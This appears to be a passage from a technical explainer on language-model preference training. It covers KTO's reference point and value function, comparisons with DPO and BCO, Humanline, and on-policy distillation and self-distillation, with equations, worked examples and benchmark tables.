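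With these values, a gain of $100 has a felt value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a felt value of −129.5. A gain of $200 has a felt value of 105.9, less than twice that of $100. If someone could lose $100 on a coin toss, a win would have to pay about $251 for the bet to feel fair, leaving aside how people misjudge probabilities.

### How KTO turns a label into an update

In KTO, the outcome is a log ratio instead of a sum of money:

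z = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

DPO's implicit reward is the same quantity multiplied by β. The reference point is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of this log ratio over the policy's own answers:

z0 = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

An answer is therefore above the reference point if its log ratio is higher than that of the policy's answers on average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found the original value function numerically unstable in training. (Its slope becomes infinite at z0.) They replaced it with the logistic function σ, which is also steepest near the reference point and flattens on both sides:

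v = λ_D · σ(β · (z − z0)) if the answer has a good label

v = λ_U · σ(β · (z0 − z)) if the answer has a bad label

Training maximizes the average of v. A higher β makes the curve flatten sooner. The factors λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count, and both are 1 by default. With s = σ(β · (z − z0)), the update weight is

+λ_D · β · s · (1 − s) for a good answer

−λ_U · β · s · (1 − s) for a bad answer

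Computing z0 exactly would mean sampling new answers from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt and averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs. For a batch of three pairs with log ratios of 1.2, −0.3 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.5. If the average is negative, KTO uses 0, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

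Correctly matched answers would give a worse estimate of the reference point z0, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, so their log ratios are unusually large. But the policy would not normally generate a mismatched answer either, so the estimate is still biased. If the reference model has already been trained to imitate the good answers in the data, the estimate soon approaches zero, and trainers can skip it and set z0 to 0.

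### What the reference point changes

In KTO, an answer's label decides whether it counts as good, and z0 is the reference point its log ratio is compared with. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) instead print the value function with its case chosen by whether the log ratio is above or below z0. Taken literally, their formula would push every answer further from z0, so a good answer that started below z0 would become even less likely. Their experiments used a standard implementation of KTO, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

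In KTO, the label alone determines the direction of an example's update, with a positive weight for a good answer and a negative weight for a bad one. The reference point changes only the update's size, through the slope factor s · (1 − s), which peaks at 0.25 when z equals z0. The table shows this factor for β = 0.5.

| Log ratio, z | Slope factor, z0 = 0 | Slope factor, z0 = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
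| 0 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.0025 | 0.045 |

An answer with a log ratio of 6 gets an update more than five times as large when z0 is 6 as when z0 is 0. Training usually makes the log ratios of good answers positive and those of bad answers negative. A rising z0 therefore keeps the updates for good answers from shrinking and makes the updates for bad answers smaller.

In the three-answer example, eight updates raised B's probability from 0.3 to 0.52, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, which serves as z0, was 0.31. B's log ratio is then 0.55, which is above z0. At β = 1, B still gets a weight of about −0.25 if a user labels it bad and +0.25 if good. Setting z0 to 0 would change these weights only to −0.23 and +0.23. The reference point matters more for long answers, whose log ratios can differ by tens of nats.

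If the value function were a straight line, its slope would be the same everywhere and z0 would have no effect. Subtracting a baseline in REINFORCE, by contrast, changes individual weights even when the changes cancel on average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an intuition for using the KL divergence as the reference point z0. If the policy raises a good answer's probability in a crude way that also raises the KL divergence, z0 rises too and v does not improve, so the policy has to learn what specifically makes the answer good. However, KTO treats z0 as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so the update contains no term that lowers the KL divergence. A higher z0 only makes KTO keep raising the good answer's probability for longer.

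KTO is not loss-averse by default, though the name "Kahneman-Tversky" can also suggest that it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists default weights of 1 for both good examples (λ_D) and bad ones (λ_U). The logistic curve is also symmetric. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. This gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones. They suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic outputs, where avoiding bad answers matters more.

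### Removing parts of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by training a model based on Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They split the dataset's preference pairs into good and bad answers for KTO. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
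| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with a concave curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | not reported |

Fixing z0 at 0 lowered KTO's score by about 4 points on each of the first two tests, but KTO still did much better than DPO. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. If so, the drop from 53.5 to 49.5 is only eight problems. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, the model's score fell from 36.3 before training to 31.2 after KTO.

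The shape of the curve mattered more. When a straight line replaced the logistic curve, the BBH score collapsed to 6.1. With a straight line, a bad answer keeps its full negative weight however unlikely it becomes, as in the off-policy REINFORCE run that collapsed in Le Roux and colleagues' experiment. The logistic curve prevents this because its slope shrinks as the answer's log ratio falls.

The concave curve's gradient also falls to nearly zero once an answer is far on the right side of z0. But it is largest for answers far on the wrong side, such as a good answer that the policy has made very unlikely. The logistic curve's gradient is close to zero for these answers too. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this small gradient helps because many such examples are mislabeled. It can also keep KTO from learning examples that are correct but hard, and they recommend a lower β and more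 passes through the data if that happens.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with an image generator in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*. They trained Stable Diffusion on about 238,000 images labelled good and 691,000 labelled bad, and the logistic curve again worked better than a concave or a convex one.

### KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter ones, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced long, rambling answers and invented whole conversations.

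They also checked whether KTO benefited from data that had originally come in pairs. They discarded 90% of the good examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still beat DPO, which had the full dataset. In another test on Mistral 7B, KTO trained on only one answer per prompt and 72% less data. It beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, though the margins of error were almost 4 points each.

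Later comparisons were less favourable to KTO. In *RePO* (2025), it scored below DPO in 10 of 12 results. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks KTO tenth of 11 methods on MT-Bench, a conversation test. KTO averaged 8.78 out of 10, against 9.05 for DPO. Nearly all of the gap came from one Mistral model, on which KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. The two methods tied on Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

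Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved win rates about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the same learning rate for every method, which may have disadvantaged KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, although they also used DPO's rate for KTO in most of their comparisons.

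The ranking can also depend on earlier training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. The table shows how often a GPT-5-nano judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

| Preparation by imitation | DPO | KTO |
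|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 38.3 | 51.1 |
| Reddit and news summaries | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| News summaries | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Summaries of news by a larger model, also used as the preferred answers | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Changing the preparation moved the scores more than switching between DPO and KTO did, and neither method was consistently better.

More precise labels can help KTO too. A program that fails its tests may still contain several correct functions, but ordinary KTO lowers the probability of all of them. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested each function separately and added a KTO loss for each one, with its own reference point. On LiveCodeBench, this improved on ordinary KTO by 7.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 9.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Replacing the test results with a language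 model's judgements made the trained model worse, because the judge marked too many correct functions as faulty.

### Reference points without psychology

Good and bad labels can train a policy without any theory of human value. Jung and colleagues treat the policy as a classifier that should give good answers high implicit rewards and bad answers low ones. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), starts from an inequality that holds for any two answers and any constant δ:

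−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w − δ) − log σ(δ − r_l)

The left side is DPO's loss for a pair of answers. The right side is an upper bound on that loss and has a separate term for each answer, so the answers don't have to come in pairs.

The choice of δ determines how close that ceiling is. The gap depends on

e^(δ − r_w) + e^(r_l − δ)

which is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. If the good answer's reward is 4 and the bad one's is 2, the expression is about 7.4 at δ = 0 and 0.74 at δ = 3. BCO therefore uses the midpoint between the average reward of good answers and that of bad answers. Adding this shift clearly improved the classifier in both datasets tested, so a reference point can be useful for purely mathematical reasons. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) likewise describes BCO as preserving informative gradients across examples.

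One shared reference point cannot correct for differences between prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its good labels will be on writing and most of its bad labels on code, and training may teach it to avoid code-like answers. BCO gives more weight to bad answers on prompts that resemble those with good answers. Jung and colleagues compared KTO and BCO on data with good labels mostly on one type of task and bad labels mostly on another. When only a quarter of the data had both labels for the same prompts, KTO made the model worse on the second type, while BCO improved it.

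*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses the batch's average estimated log ratio as the reference point. The model it trains refines a whole text in parallel, and calculating the KL divergence for such a model requires too much computation. The average keeps examples near the steep part of the curve, and the trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another. Without a KL version to compare against, these results don't show which reference point is better, but KTO's loss can evidently work without a KL estimate.

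*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO to an ordinary yes/no classifier. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability of p and the reference model always gives it 0.5, the distance from the reference point works out as

z − z0 = (1 − p) · log [p / (1 − p)]

The logarithm is the log-odds of "yes". In this case, KTO is a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the log-odds from its inputs and converts them into a probability.

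### Do DPO and PPO already contain human biases?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that successful training methods work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a family of human-aware losses, which subtract a reference point from an answer's log ratio and apply a value function to the result. The value function only has to be non-decreasing. They named the losses by analogy with hardware-aware software and do not claim that the losses are fully aware of human behaviour.

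DPO's value function is log σ, which is steeper for losses than for gains. The loss slope is about 2.7 times the gain slope at a distance of 1 from the reference point and 7.4 times at a distance of 2, whereas in the median human curve it is 2.25 times at every distance. DPO's curve also gets steeper as losses grow, while the human curve gets flatter.

The connection with PPO is looser. In the proof that PPO's clipped loss belongs to the family, the reference point is the average log ratio under a mixture of the old and new policies, constructed so that this average is 0. The advantage enters as a separate multiplier, so the baseline that determines the sign of a PPO update is different from the proof's reference point. For a positive advantage, the value function rises increasingly fast until it reaches the clipping limit, so it does not show diminishing sensitivity in the usual sense.

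The definition is also too broad to support strong conclusions. The straight-line version of KTO, which scored 6.1 on BBH, meets it as well.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a version of PPO that uses fixed data, with two methods outside that family on the same seven Llama and Pythia models. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but were significantly better only at 13 billion parameters and above. The PPO version used rewards of +1 and −1 and matched DPO on every model except the largest. The four methods differ in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show that resemblance to human judgement caused the difference. SimPO, which has no reference model and falls outside the family, beat DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests.

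### Humanline and perceived probability

KTO leaves out the part of prospect theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add it. In the theory, a person perceives a cumulative probability a as

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is below 1 for most people. With γ = 0.6, a 1% chance feels like about 6% and a 90% chance feels like about 70%. People therefore give too much weight to rare, extreme outcomes.

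Liu and colleagues argue that answers should appear in the training data as often as people imagine the policy would produce them. Fresh answers from the policy match those frequencies more closely than answers from another model, which would help explain why on-policy training often works better. They also propose imitating human perception directly by randomly accepting or rejecting tokens, based on the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each token. They prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of this procedure.

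The proof is weaker evidence about people than it sounds. The human formula gives a random threshold whose distribution depends on γ. To obtain clipping, Liu and colleagues allow a more general distribution and shrink its randomness to zero, which leaves a fixed threshold at a value they choose. The same method would produce almost any clipping range, whether or not that range matched human perception.

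The practical method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every k steps, it replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy from just before the latest update. It also clips each token's probability ratio to the range 0.22 to 4.48 before calculating the loss.

The tests used Llama3-8B-Instruct and an instruction-following dataset. With the ordinary methods, training on fresh answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. With the two changes, training on the fixed dataset did about as well as training on fresh answers, and for GRPO it was more than six times faster. Data quality still mattered, since training on the quarter of answers to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability gave much worse results.

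In mathematics, the changes let a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generate new answers every 64 steps instead of every step and still reach the same final accuracy of 59.3%. Replacing the reference model at every step made the reward collapse on this task, but replacing it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

Updating the reference model produced most of the improvement in instruction following, but closing the gap completely also required clipping. A simpler explanation for KTO than human perception is that a recent reference model keeps the log ratios small, so examples stay on the steep part of the value function and continue to affect training. Once a token's probability has changed too much, clipping stops it from contributing further. This explanation also fits the gain in mathematics, where a checker decides which answers are correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may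 still matter because people invented the language in which the model reasons.

### What benchmarks can show about people

The ablations suggest that the most human-like settings do not work best, so KTO's better benchmark scores do not support the psychological account. Setting λ_D = 0.5 makes bad labels count twice as much as good ones, close to the median human ratio of 2.25, and it lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. The logistic curve also flattens much faster than the human one. Between distances of 1 and 100 from the reference point, the slope of the median human curve falls to 58% of its initial value, while the slope of the logistic curve with β = 0.1 falls to about 0.02%. KTO's ability to ignore outliers, which may explain much of its success, is therefore mostly a property of the logistic function and not of human judgement.

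One result suggests that KTO captures something people value. Ethayarajh and colleagues had human raters compare answers from two Mistral models with reference answers, using 214 comparisons for each model. The raters preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, at 65.2% and 60.0%. But people could prefer KTO's answers for many reasons, such as their length, without judging text as KTO's formula does.

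People's reference point for text is also probably not a KL divergence. Readers don't know how probable a reply was under the model being trained or the reference model, and most have never used the reference model. They probably judge a reply against what they hoped for, earlier replies in the conversation, or replies from another assistant. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that people overweight examples they have seen recently, so a biased estimate of the reference point z0 might be realistic. But KTO's particular bias comes from pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

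Preference pairs cannot show which reference point people use when they judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged but, if the reference point stays fixed, changes how much people value each answer. Two people could therefore make identical choices while one was pleased with both answers and the other was disappointed by both. Researchers could test for the reference point more directly by showing people the same reply after better or worse ones and measuring how much their ratings changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one people apply to text, and they leave open which reference points would describe how people value text.

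## Training in which another model's probabilities supply the sign

KTO needs a label for every answer, and that label pushes all the answer's tokens in the same direction. On-policy distillation needs no labels and can push each token in its own direction. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. A second model, the teacher, processes the same text and computes a probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The update weight for the token at position t is

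log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_T is the teacher and π is the student. The weight is positive exactly when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does.

### One sentence, token by token

Suppose a prompt asks how many apples are in three bags of four, and the student writes "Three plus four is seven". The probabilities in this table are invented.

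| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| plus | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| four | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| seven | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |

The mistake is "plus", which gets by far the largest penalty. "Three" is a good first word, since "Three times four is twelve" also starts with it, but training still lowers its probability because the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did. The wrong answer, "seven", gets a positive weight because it is the natural way to finish "Three plus four is".

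*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) shows the same thing with real models. A small Qwen student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

Most of the training signal comes from a few tokens. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a token's update is proportional to its absolute weight times (1 − the student's probability for that token). By this measure, "plus" accounts for about 99% of the total in the example. In the responses of the paper's trained model, the 10% of tokens with the largest gaps between teacher and student accounted for 75% of the total.

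### What the student is trained towards

Unlike a baseline, the student's log-probability depends on which token the student chose, so the effect of subtracting it does not cancel. The subtraction makes the average weight at each position equal to minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The ideal student therefore copies the teacher's probabilities, rather than always choosing the teacher's most probable token as it would without the subtraction. This is why the student's probability for "Three" should fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

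On-policy distillation is therefore the KL-penalized objective with the reward removed and the teacher as the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab points out that training code that already has a KL penalty can run on-policy distillation after a one-line change.

In the three-answer example, suppose the teacher is the optimal policy for a KL penalty with β = 0.5, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. For a student that starts at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are −0.77, +0.23 and +1.23. Each weight is the difference between the answer's reward and the soft value of 0.384, divided by β. Training on the probabilities of a teacher that was itself trained on a reward can therefore train the student on that reward, without anyone scoring the student's answers. But if the teacher gave A a higher probability than the student does, the same procedure would train the student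 towards A, whatever the rewards were.

In the exact gradient of the KL divergence, each token's weight also includes the gaps of all later tokens. "Three" would then get −3.03, because the mistake came after it. Thinking Machines Lab found that counting later tokens did not improve performance, and most systems use only the current token's gap.

### Results and costs

Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate reasoning on 400,000 prompts, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier trend, the lab estimated that imitation alone would need 2 million prompts to reach 70%. This would take 9 times as much compute as distillation, or 30 times as much counting the compute the teacher uses to write the examples.

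They wanted to replicate a result from the Qwen3 technical report, which had compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a similar model. The table shows the Qwen team's figures.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's text | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

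These hours don't include training the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for the original base model. Distillation recovered the teacher's score in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. But the lab first needed reinforcement learning to find the better policy, so only a developer who already has a suitable teacher saves that compute.

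In 2026, many developers used the method to combine several specialists into one model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a single model tends to lose skills it learned in one stage of reinforcement learning during the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist in each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilling the specialists into one student.

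In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all from the same starting model. The table shows averages over the three domains, on a scale where 0 is the starting model's score and 1 is the score of the specialist in each domain.

| Method | Score |
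|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 |
| Imitating the specialists' responses | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

Distillation came close to the specialists' level after about 25,000 to 30,000 responses in instruction following and software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. But training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 responses. The practical advantage is that separate teams can train specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one of them.

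Each response needs only one teacher, so training with many teachers doesn't require running them all at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. The developers kept one teacher at a time on the graphics processors and swapped in the others from ordinary memory.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of 70% internal company documents and 30% chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts, which brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

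### Implicit process rewards

Log ratios can also score tokens in ordinary reinforcement learning. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, and training one usually requires people or programs to label the steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids this by training a scorer, π_s, on whole answers marked right or wrong. The scorer is a language model, and training adjusts it so that its implicit reward, defined as in DPO, predicts the mark. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so each token's share can serve as its own reward:

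r_t = β · log [π_s(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The sum of these rewards up to any point in the response is a forecast of the final result. The forecast is a soft value like β log Z, but taken over the reference model's possible completions from that point. A token counts as good if it raises the forecast, much as with PPO's critic.

The implicit reward's formula resembles the one for on-policy distillation but leaves out the policy's own probability. Suppose a scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6, its reference model gives it 0.3, and the policy gives it 0.9. The implicit reward is 0.69β, whereas the weight would be −0.41 if the scorer were a distillation teacher. The implicit reward stays positive however likely the policy makes the token, while distillation stops once the student matches the teacher. As with any other reward, the training algorithm still has to subtract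 a baseline or add a KL penalty.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites PRIME (2025) as one of several methods that use implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the separate scorer with the policy itself. All the process rewards are then zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

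These rewards are not very good at finding mistakes. When *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested them on locating the errors in a solution, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 24 to 25 out of 100. Training fits the total for a response, so with limited data the total can be accurate even if individual tokens get the wrong share. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, implicit rewards still outperformed other process reward models on competition mathematics, and adding step labels brought no further gain. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that when the policy is its own scorer, a positive log ratio shows only that the policy has become more confident than the reference model, so the method uses the outcome of the whole response to decide the direction.

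### A model as its own teacher

Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote Python code that counted up to, but not including, n + 1, so the result included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gave the faulty part of its code a much lower probability. If a token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, for instance, its weight would be −2.2.

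Unlike GRPO, this method can learn from a group in which every attempt failed, because the error messages still contain information. On LiveCodeBench problems with such feedback, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The method reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. It still beat GRPO when they gave every token in a response the same averaged weight. Part of the gain therefore came from the feedback and part from scoring tokens separately.

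Results depended on what the feedback contained. Training with error messages alone reached 39.9%, training with a correct solution from another of the model's own attempts reached 42.6%, and using both reached 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because it made the teacher more likely to agree with the attempt. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

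Extra information can also make the teacher a misleading standard. A teacher that has seen the solution may give a high probability to an unexplained jump to the right answer. The student doesn't see the solution when it answers a new question, so it can only learn to guess. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, reports that giving the teacher extra information lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, but helped instruction-tuned models. The review finds that partial information, such as error feedback, is less of a problem.

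### How the reference model changes the token reward

Ordinary on-policy distillation has no reference model, but Yang and colleagues show that adding one leads to a more general method. For any third model π_ref,

log (π_T / π) = log (π_T / π_ref) − log (π / π_ref)

The first term on the right works as a reward, and the second as a KL penalty with β = 1. The reference model cancels, so its choice makes no difference. Multiplying the reward by a factor λ changes that. The weight becomes

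log (π_T / π) + (λ − 1) · log (π_T / π_ref)

With λ above 1, training pushes the student beyond the teacher, in the direction of the change from the reference model to the teacher. In the three-answer example, λ = 2.5 turns the target for β = 0.5 into the target for β = 0.2, which raises C's probability from 0.34 to 0.78.

The reference model can now affect a token's sign. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.6.

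| Reference model's probability | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.2, the teacher's probability is higher, so extrapolation favours the token even though the student's probability already exceeds the teacher's. If the reference model gives it 0.7, the teacher's probability is lower, and the penalty grows.

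Yang and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teachers were copies of this model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and the reference model was the original. The table gives average scores on four mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
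| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

With λ = 1.25, the students surpassed their teachers. Training the mathematics teacher for another 100 steps raised its score only to 46.9, so its training had not simply ended too early. But λ = 1.5 could make training unstable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose log ratios are large by chance. Responses also became longer as λ increased.

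The choice of reference model matters most when the teacher is larger than the student. With the student's starting version as the reference, the log ratio mixes what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning with all the other differences between a large model and a small one. Using the teacher before reinforcement learning as the reference isolates what the teacher learned from that training. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this choice of reference improved results on mathematics and code. However, the developer needs access to the earlier version of the teacher and has to run it on every response.

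### When the teacher is a poor standard

A low KL divergence always means that the student behaves in ways that are likely under the teacher, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls the KL reward "unhackable". This protects against exploiting the reward only as far as the teacher's own behaviour is desirable.

A teacher with higher scores can still make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had produced from R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning. Distilling JustRL-1.5B with R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher removed almost all the gains from reinforcement learning, as expected. Using R1-Distill-7B as the teacher had the same effect, although this larger model from the same family scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The larger teacher apparently behaved much like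 the smaller one, and the student learned to imitate that behavior.

Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a much stronger Qwen model of 235 billion parameters. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 65.3%. The stronger model's probabilities differed more from the student's, with an initial KL divergence per token of about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. The score fell to 0.4% in a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position instead of only the token the student chose.

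Long responses cause a different problem, because the teacher has to judge tokens that follow text it would never have written. Li and colleagues cut off long student solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the cut came after 1,000 tokens, the teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but after 16,000 tokens its lead was only 2 points. In training, limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per response worked best, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 made training unstable, starting at the ends of responses.

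The teacher's signal is weakest where the student most needs correction. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy drops markedly when it continues from longer stretches of an incorrect solution. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains that after a mistake, the teacher splits its probability between continuing the faulty argument and turning back. If the student gets stuck repeating itself, the teacher may predict more repetition, and the signal disappears. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a training run on problems that the student had failed. The student's KL divergence from the teacher fell, but so did its accuracy on new problems.

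Likelihood carries some information about correctness. Li and colleagues averaged the token weights over each response and compared randomly chosen correct responses with randomly chosen incorrect ones. The correct response scored higher 73% of the time with a teacher that improved the student, and 75% of the time with a teacher that didn't. A teacher can therefore rank whole responses reasonably well even when training on its token weights doesn't improve the student.

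### Replies to these problems

One remedy is to bring the student and teacher closer together before distillation. Li and colleagues first had a student imitate 200,000 of the teacher's responses, which clearly improved results. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct solutions from beginnings that the student wrote. Another approach is to use less of the teacher's signal. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the full response when the student succeeds but only on the beginning when it fails.

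Developers can also add an outcome reward, which provides the check on correctness that likelihood lacks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 309 billion parameters, gives the combined weight as

log (π_T / π) + α · A

where A is the advantage from a method such as GRPO and α controls its influence. If α · A is −0.2 for the wrong answer about apples, the weight of "seven" changes from +0.07 to −0.13. But "four" and "is" become negative too, because the outcome advantage is the same for every token.

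If the weights counted later tokens as well, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the teacher as the reference model and β equal to 1/α. The student's target is then the teacher adjusted towards higher rewards, rather than the teacher itself. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a later MiMo model uses the outcome reward for this reason, to free the student from the limits of any single teacher.

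The MiMo-V2-Flash results show that a student can end up on either side of its teacher.

| Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In creative writing, the teacher was the student's own starting version, yet the score still fell by almost four points.

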